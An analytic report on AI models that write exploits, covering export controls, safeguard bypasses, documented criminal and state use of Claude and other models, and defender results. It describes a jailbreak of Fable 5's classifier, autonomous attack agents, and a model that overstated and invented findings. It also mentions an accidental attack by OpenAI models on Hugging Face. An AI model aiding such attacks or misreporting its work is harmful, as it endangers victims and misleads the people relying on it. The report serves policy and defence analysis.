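An attacker who fails every identity check can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. Verified access therefore restricts only capabilities that the best open-weight models lack.

Anthropic took this into account in its case for Project Glasswing, which aimed to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. O'Shei welcomes a head start but points out that everyone else still has to cope once equivalent models spread. For Mythos 5, the head start lasted roughly half a year. Makers who act quickly can repair a lot of important software in that time, but Bookdesk's libraries may take longer than that to install an update.

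Once an open-weight model matches an older closed model, keeping the closed one behind identity checks makes little sense. An attacker can get the same help from the open-weight model, while an honest researcher still has to prove her identity and wait. OpenAI and Anthropic could loosen the rules for each model as open-weight models match it, and reserve the strictest checks for their newest models. OpenAI did something similar in November, when it opened GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to every Red customer the same day it gave GPT‑6 Cyber to a select few.

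## Export controls on models that can write exploits

Governments can also decide who gets these models, so far mainly through export controls, which require a licence before certain goods or know-how go abroad. Customs officers can inspect physical goods for weapons, but exploits are sent as text, and a model can write them for a foreign user even if only its answers leave the country.

### Intrusion software

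The first serious attempt to define exploit code in export law was a response to spyware. In the early 2010s, researchers found that repressive governments were using European surveillance software against activists. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In December 2013, its members added "intrusion software" to their shared list, which each member puts into its own law.

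To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox. It must also extract or change data, or divert a program so that it runs instructions from outside. An exploit that used Bookdesk's title flaw to take over a well-defended computer would probably qualify. The librarian's file would not, because it only causes a crash. The web request that opens a neighbour's loan record probably wouldn't either, because Bookdesk has no countermeasure there to defeat.

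Wassenaar's members controlled the tools for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Controlling the software would have made anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone an exporter. The control on technology alarmed security researchers because, in export law, "technology" includes technical knowledge. A researcher in Ohio might have needed a licence to write to a software maker in Germany explaining how an attacker could exploit its product.

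When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. The same year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because the controls were difficult to comply with.

The United States went back to the other members, and in December 2017 they agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The first exemption covers reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The second covers exchanging necessary information with the people responsible for resolving a cyber incident. The Ohio researcher's letter is now exempt if sent to the software maker, but may still need a licence if sent to a spyware company.

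The American rule that took effect in 2022 also considers authorisation. It lets companies export many security tools without an individual licence, unless they know or have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

A general-purpose AI model does not fit the Wassenaar entry well. Claude Fable 5 can write exploits, but Anthropic did not specially design it for that purpose. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which had extra training in exploitation, fits better. When the US government acted against Fable 5, it named the model directly and didn't need to decide whether the model was intrusion software.

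### The June 2026 order

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular firm that it needs a licence for a specific export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applied to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

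The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, but Reuters obtained a copy. According to Reuters, as relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, the stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

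The immediate cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Broadly, the bypass concerned the overlap between repairing code and finding its flaws. A model can't add Bookdesk's missing length check without detecting that it is missing. Blocking every sign of flaw-finding would therefore block a lot of repair work too, so a classifier that allows repairs will let some flaw-finding through.

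On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic says it will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. It also says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

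The order was about foreign nationals, but none of these changes keeps them from using Fable 5, which returned to users worldwide. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concern about foreign access. One plausible explanation is that officials were mainly worried about the safeguards, and export law was the fastest way to take the model offline.

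### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tried weaker models and reports that several, including Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which had done badly on ExploitBench.

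This is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers little uplift. It is weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because the vulnerabilities may have been easy ones, like the FreeBSD flaw that Fort's small models recognised. The bypass would matter more if the same technique could have unlocked the hard tasks that only Fable 5's underlying model could do. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any such capabilities, and that the behaviour it unlocked was in the safety margin of probably harmless requests.

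CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the bypass alone was a weak reason for shutting down the model, although officials could not have known the results of those tests on 12 June.

They also had no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of offensive task it unlocks, how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion. A company has an interest in giving low scores to jailbreaks of its own models, so a scale like this would be more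 useful to governments if someone else did the scoring.

### Objections to the order and to the launch

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had helped the US government negotiate the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions, argued that the June order harmed defence. The order's licence requirement covered every foreign person, so it had no equivalent of the exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. If the volunteer who maintains Bookdesk were Canadian and the thief who wants readers' addresses were American, the order would keep the maintainer from using Fable 5 to repair her program but would not apply to the thief.

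In practice the order stopped both of them, along with the selected defenders who were using Mythos 5 to protect important software, who lost access for at least two weeks. Attackers who had been relying on Fable 5 lost access to it too, but they had other options. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes a test of vulnerability discovery by the security company Semgrep in which the Chinese model GLM‑5.2 had an F1 score of about 39%, compared with 32–37% for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. F1 combines precision with the share of real flaws found.

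That comparison doesn't show that the order was useless, because it concerns discovery, and GLM‑5.2 was much weaker at exploit development. A foreign intelligence agency could have gained a lot from Mythos 5 in June. But an agency could also get around a nationality check more easily than most users, for example by using an American's account.

Other critics thought that Anthropic had rushed the launch, and the company's own statements partly support them. Earlier in June it had said that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. This could mean that the company took the safeguards seriously or that it had left them late. Anthropic would answer that it expected people to find jailbreaks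 and therefore blocked more harmless requests than in any earlier launch.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order stretched laws about transferring sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. When the county's tester asks Fable 5 a question, Anthropic sends back an answer but not the model. If a foreign tester's question counts as an export of the model, the government can control who uses almost any powerful AI service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

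A statement from Anthropic, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. An unpublished letter to one company is far from such a process, and so is the informal request that, according to Axios, led OpenAI to limit its first release of GPT‑5.6 to a small set of approved customers later that month.

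### China's draft

According to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026), Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese officials had met domestic AI companies to discuss China's own export limits on advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The catalogue protects industrial know-how as well as security. Most of the other 17 entries concern solar panels, and the previous revision added battery manufacturing, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

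Two of the AI entries directly concern hacking. The draft would ban exports of what AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) translates as "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology". It would also restrict technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which companies could export only with a licence. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure or get past national defences, and could endanger everyone if a malicious group obtained it.

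Anthropic sorts security requests in a similar way, also treating malware more strictly than the search for flaws. A tool that disguises the fake Bookdesk update so that antivirus software misses it belongs under the ban, and a scanner that finds the missing length check belongs under the restriction. But an exploit development tool, which uses the missing check to take control of the library's computer, could go under either, depending on whether officials regard an exploit as malicious code.

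#### Large models

The draft also covers general-purpose models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict a model's core technology if the model used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, with 2.8 trillion.

These three conditions are poor measures of exploit skill. Kimi K3 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench, and a smaller model specially trained in exploitation might do much better while meeting none of them. The draft would cover such a model only through another entry, such as the two on hacking or those on models trained on sensitive Chinese data. The thresholds make more sense as a way to keep valuable technology under Chinese control. 荣 links the draft to the case of Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent whose maker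 moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal.

#### Exemptions and status

A foreign customer can still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API, because the ministry only counts installing restricted technology on computers abroad as an export, not providing access this way. The controls don't cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases of AI technology qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry expects to grant almost as soon as a company files. Automatic licensing is much milder than the limit on open-weight models that officials reportedly discussed in July.

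EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) gives an example of what the exemption leaves out. Z.ai published the weights of GLM‑5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests, GLM‑5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench runs, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. The draft would not affect copies of GLM‑5.3 that are already public.

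The ministries took comments until 15 November. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) described the proposal on 29 October, when it was still a draft, but one part had applied since 16 October. It requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without trouble and went ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing.

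The same commentary contrasts China's approach with an American habit of sorting countries into friends and rivals. The draft defines most of its controls by technology, but it also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the destination matters too.

### Code, tool, model or user

None of the three measures is aimed at the finished exploit itself.

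| Measure | What it controls | What triggers it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar entry, as amended in 2017 | Tools for making or running intrusion software, and know-how for developing it | Export without a licence | The exploit itself, public software, vulnerability disclosure, incident response |
| US order of June 2026 | Two named models | Access by any foreign person | American users and all other models |
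| China's draft of October 2026 | Technology for generating malware or finding vulnerabilities, and models that are very large, highly capable or trained on sensitive Chinese data | Transfer of the technology abroad | Use through an API or app, technology that is already public |

The American order controlled who could use a model that stayed on its developer's computers, while the Chinese draft does not restrict that use but controls the transfer of the technology itself.

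There is a good argument that the Chinese choice helps prevent misuse, since a developer has much more control over a model it provides through an API than over one whose weights someone else holds. By the same argument, publishing the weights is the riskiest kind of transfer, yet the draft makes it one of the easiest. A Chinese company that wanted to license a restricted model to a single foreign bank would have to apply for permission and name the customer. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download while the draft was still open for comment.

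## What attackers have been recorded doing with AI

What attackers use AI for partly determines how much controls on exploit-writing models can achieve. Suppose a thief steals a library's loan records with a model's help. The model may have found Bookdesk's title flaw before anyone else and written an exploit for it. It may have used the patch to write an exploit for branches that hadn't installed it. Or it may have tried one librarian's stolen password on every server in the county. Readers lose their privacy in all three cases, but the password attack needs no exploit, so a model worse at writing exploits would have helped the thief just as much with that attack.

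Most of the attacks that AI companies have described in detail are closest to the password attack. In the second half of 2026, investigators also reported AI-written exploits for flaws that software makers had just patched. There is some evidence, though less, that attackers have used AI to create zero-day exploits.

### Two campaigns in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

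Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped collect passwords, and disguised an existing tool to get it past antivirus software. It also read the stolen financial records to estimate what each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Some of the code was new, but Anthropic doesn't describe Claude finding an unknown vulnerability or writing an exploit for one. Claude mostly supplied labour, and Anthropic thinks it gave one person the impact of a criminal team. That is plausible, but nobody knows how far this criminal would have got without Claude.

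The second campaign was espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, looking for vulnerabilities, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data.

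Anthropic based that estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which reached several per second. The model's share could be even higher if measured by time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, or about 4% of the total. But the operator spent those minutes deciding whether to attack, so the percentage is a reasonable guide to how much labour the attackers saved but a poor measure of how much the attack depended on the operator.

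Claude wrote exploit code in this campaign, tailored to flaws it found in the targets' systems. The other tools were overwhelmingly open-source penetration testing tools, and the attackers' own code mainly connected them to Claude. Anthropic notes that the campaign relied little on advanced exploit development.

The model often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check all of its output, which slowed them down.

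In both campaigns, the attackers falsely claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. The espionage continued until its sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

Outsiders have little to check this account against. The espionage report doesn't name any victims or include technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other investigators could look for in their own records. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving evidence, and by September 2026 Anthropic was describing the campaign as "suspected" state-sponsored. These gaps aren't a good reason to think the campaign didn't happen, but the 80–90% figure comes only from Anthropic's reading of its own logs, and the company could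 see only the part of the operation that went through Claude.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 832 accounts, which the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done with Claude and matched it to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, producing 13,873 observations. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify, so the sample probably favours people who used Claude heavily.

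Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malware and 65% to disguise files or code, while only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The written analysis has no separate figure for exploits. The malware figure can't be used instead, because malware such as the fake Bookdesk update may not need an exploit.

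Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. The 54 accounts that moved through victims' networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and this technique predicted a high score better than any other. The highest-scoring actors were also three to five times as likely as the rest to use Claude for other work inside a network, such as extracting passwords.

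Technical skill was a poor predictor of the rest of the score, with a correlation of only 0.28. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship would account for less than 8% of the variation in each case.

People who used Claude to move through networks score higher partly because of how the score is built. Someone already inside a network has a victim, and that should add points for harm. Guru and colleagues sensibly removed skill from the score before comparing the two, but they don't report a similar check for activity inside networks. The small number of people who used Claude this way is more informative than their higher scores.

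The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see a real shift toward work inside victims' networks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

#### What the catalogue of techniques misses

The attackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, though they used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. According to Guru and colleagues, the campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude choose and carry out one step after another.

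MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue classifies the steps in an attack. It has an entry for stealing a password and another for using it to log in elsewhere, but none for whether a person or a model decided where to try it. An investigator who counts techniques would therefore give the same rating to a criminal who asks Claude about 30 techniques one at a time and to a system that carries out all 30 by itself. Anthropic is discussing additions to the catalogue with MITRE.

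### Spies and thieves in 2026

Free agent frameworks such as PentAGI soon reproduced much of the espionage group's software, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack. The attackers ranged from state services to a lone hacktivist.

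One recorded attacker was a Russian-speaking spy whose activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and relied heavily on phishing. When a security product detected the operation's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic lists an exploit chain for iPhones among the group's tools but doesn't say that Claude wrote it.

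In part of this campaign, the attackers compromised companies that run hotel Wi‑Fi to reach particular guests, and Microsoft had published its own report on that method in July 2026. Microsoft's report makes it much more likely that Anthropic described the attack correctly, though it doesn't confirm how much of the work AI did.

Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, which steals data and demands payment, mostly began their attacks with stolen passwords and access keys. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that programmers had left in the code. Another took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These tokens let software log in without a password. In a third case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in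 about three hours.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google found a similar case, in which attackers used AI agents to compromise a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords, all in less than six hours.

A safeguard that blocked only exploit development would have done little to stop most of these thefts. Anthropic argues that commentators focus too much on exploits, and that the greater risk is that AI makes every stage of an attack faster and cheaper. Its own cases support that argument, at least for the models attackers used up to August.

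### Exploits for published flaws

AI-written exploits appear more often in attacks on flaws that others have already found. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google's analysts think attackers may find this a more efficient use of a model than searching for zero-days.

State-backed groups were already using AI to work on published vulnerabilities in the spring. Google's analysts saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse these vulnerabilities and check proof-of-concept exploits. The analysts judged that managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI.

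The clearest case of widespread harm involves PaperCut, which makes software for managing office printers. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in its servers as zero-days. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign tracked by the security firm GreyNoise hit hundreds of organisations, apparently with exploits the attackers had built with AI. In one intrusion, the attackers gained administrator control of the network within minutes.

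Riley doesn't link the first attackers, who had working exploits before disclosure, to AI. Skilled people might have built exploits within four days without a model. AI may have made the later campaign faster or allowed less skilled people to run it, but the public evidence doesn't show how much difference it made.

Many AI-written exploits don't work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after two PHP flaws were patched on 21 October, but most were useless and probably written by AI, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Counting published exploits would therefore greatly overstate what attackers could do.

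#### An attack without a human operator

In February 2026, Google said attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents to help develop malware and other tools. In September, it still had not seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, announced that attackers had carried one out.

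The group's researchers found a system on an exposed server and named it exploit_agent. Its operator apparently spoke Russian. The system monitored popular web software for patches, worked out what each patch fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it, without a person directing the steps. It used several models, including leading ones and others that ran on computers the attackers controlled.

Google believes this was the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. A person still built the system, and the victims' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, presumably reflecting someone's interests. That data is good evidence that the operator broke in somewhere, but weaker evidence that they used an AI-written exploit to get in, because the same server held password-guessing tools.

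*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Some AI-written exploits failed, and autonomous tools often left traces that defenders could recognise. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale.

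The other tools in Google's November findings were less novel. One attacker used an open-source framework called CAIRN during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector, and another used a modified version of PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for vulnerabilities. Both programs automated attack steps that people had previously carried out with ordinary tools.

### Zero-days

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

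The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, though an attacker still needed a valid password. The flaw was a logic error, an exception the developer had written that trusted users when it shouldn't have. Like Bookdesk's reader-number flaw, it takes little work to exploit once noticed, so the case is better evidence about finding vulnerabilities than about developing difficult exploits.

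Google has "high confidence" that a model helped with both the discovery and the exploit, although it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. The evidence is largely the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are convincing signs that a model wrote the script, but the script would look the same if a person had found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google adds that models are good at spotting this kind of logical mistake, which conventional scanners tend to miss, so AI discovery is plausible but not established.

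Anthropic's September report has stronger evidence, because the company could see the work as it happened. A Chinese-speaking group set Claude to search for vulnerabilities in network devices and security products around the clock. AI agents examined the software, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's laboratory. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In a separate effort, the group found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and confirmed them in its laboratory. The same research led to working exploits for several families of devices.

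The group targeted about 50 organisations. It tried to exploit the same kinds of devices at government bodies in several countries, but Anthropic reports no successful break-in by that route. The group did compromise an education-technology company and a retailer. Although it had a supply of new exploits, it gained some of its access through weak or stolen passwords.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the operation to two Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic describes a larger team that included two undergraduates. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. The students were not novices, so the case doesn't show that a model can turn an untrained person into a zero-day researcher.

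None of the cyber operations in the September report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The Chinese group did its research with some combination of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This fits AISLE's finding that ordinary models can discover many vulnerabilities when someone with expertise builds a good system around them.

Google's overall count of exploited zero-days has also risen. Otto reports 22 in August 2026, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. If zero-days arrived independently at a rate of 11 a month, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation, since only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. But they don't arrive independently, because attackers often combine two flaws, as they did with PaperCut. Better detection would also raise the count, and the total doesn't show how many exploits involved AI.

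### What the records miss

Nearly all of these cases come from companies that sell AI, and those companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are notable and novel rather than typical. Martin reports that security experts largely praised that report, which, unlike similar reports from OpenAI, included technical indicators that other defenders could use. But the report gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Without such figures, a growing number of published cases could mean more attacks, better detection or more willingness to disclose attacks.

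The companies also have products to promote. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings alongside the company's AI defence product. Anthropic argues in its espionage report that the abilities the attackers misused also make Claude crucial for defence. These interests are a reason to look for outside confirmation of claims such as "first" and "autonomous". They don't make the findings false, and it is embarrassing for a company to admit that criminals used its product.

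Detected attackers may be unusually careless. Google's researchers found exploit_agent because its operator had left the server exposed, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates revealed the address of his own server. The May exploit still contained explanatory comments, which helped Google identify it as AI-written and would have taken a minute to delete.

The published record is least complete for open-weight models, because developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Suppose 60 attackers use a company's hosted model and 40 use downloaded ones. If the company detects 30 of the first group and investigators happen to find two of the second, open-weight models will appear in two of the 32 published cases, or about 6%, although 40% of the attackers used one. The records in Anthropic's September report end in August, before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they can't include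 attacks that used an open-weight model of that strength.

Attackers can also hide on hosted models by using API keys stolen from companies, which makes the activity appear to come from an honest customer. Anthropic found a hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. According to Matthews, some victims of such theft faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Victims notice a bill that large, but they might miss an attacker who uses each stolen account only a little.

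The absence of attacks with Fable and Mythos is weak evidence that their safeguards work. Anthropic's September report covers nine months, but Fable 5 was on general release for only about two of them, and Mythos models were available only to selected organisations. There was little time for attackers to learn how to misuse either, or for Anthropic to discover any misuse.

A search for malicious users would also miss accidents like the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026, which Otto mentions.

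Investigators who start from a break-in can see attacks that no AI company has detected. Google has both Gemini's records and the work of Mandiant, its incident response business, which helps it report attacks in which it doesn't think Gemini played a part. But these investigators usually have to infer AI's role from the style of the code or the speed of the attack. The company that runs the model knows what the model did, but may not know what happened to the victim. The hotel Wi‑Fi attacks are unusually well documented because Anthropic had the attackers' conversations with Claude, and Microsoft had studied how they delivered their malware.

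## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders use the same models as attackers, and the best-connected defenders got the strongest models first. A record of attacks therefore can't show which side has gained more from AI, especially since security fixes, unlike break-ins, usually don't make the news.

### Uplift on both sides

Uplift, the gain from a model over the tools a person already had, can be written as a subtraction:

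uplift = result with the model − result with existing tools

Existing tools include scanners, published exploits and any other model the person can get. These tools improve over time, so the uplift from a model can fall to zero even if the model doesn't change.

Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, for example, a flaw from 2021. If someone jailbreaks a model today and has it find Log4Shell, the gain is zero on the jailbreak scale proposed by Anthropic. Scoring then stops, and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating however easy it is to repeat. The same jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw then.

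The same calculation applies to defenders. Maintainers of the affected software would also have gained a great deal from the finding in December 2021, but would gain nothing from it today. The advantage goes to whichever side gets the finding first and can act on it sooner, so high uplift doesn't by itself favour either. The two sides also have different amounts of work to do, because an attacker needs an exploit, while a defender needs a fix and has to get everyone to install it.

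### The arguments

One argument that defenders gain more is that they have better access to the software. Bookdesk's maker has the source code, while a thief may have only the compiled program that the library bought. The maker can also search each new version for flaws before releasing it, and a single fix protects every library that installs it.

In 2025, Guo and colleagues set out the case that attackers gain more. An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. An attacker loses little when an attack fails and can try again, whereas a false alarm or a faulty fix can interrupt a hospital's work. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and many systems get the fix late or never.

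Access to source code is probably the weakest of these advantages, because anyone can read open-source code and Guo and colleagues expect AI to get better at working out what compiled programs do. The other arguments depend on how quickly people find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. A lot of evidence on all three appeared in 2026.

### Searching first

Project Glasswing was a large test of whether defenders could make use of a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of these findings yet, because Anthropic and its partners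 are withholding details until users have time to update.

Public records also show a jump. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations was already 142% above the 2025 baseline in April, and 262% above it in May. Extra spending on searches, including through OpenAI's Daybreak, may explain part of the rise. That makes it harder to measure Mythos Preview's effect, but it matters less for comparing attackers and defenders, because defenders found the flaws either way. However, if spending explains much of the jump, attackers could have bought similar results with older models.

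Mozilla had one of the best results. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, although it didn't find any new kinds of vulnerability.

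The maintainers of curl had a very different experience. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in its first search and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. By November, Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. The project had rejected 19 of the first 34, confirmed six as low-severity, and still had nine to assess.

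A very strong model searched curl, a well-checked program, and found almost nothing that would help an attacker. This is disappointing for Anthropic but encouraging for people who use curl, and it is the result a successful defence should produce. Firefox is a much larger program, but its 271 flaws suggest that even a well-funded project was far from that standard.

### Reports and fixes

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software for flaws, and publishes running totals. The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

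| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the number without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those need no patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November total to maintainers without an outside check, so they may include false alarms, and other reports repeat known flaws.

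In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The dashboard shows 629 for the same date. The ledger probably lags behind the dashboard, since Garrity notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches.

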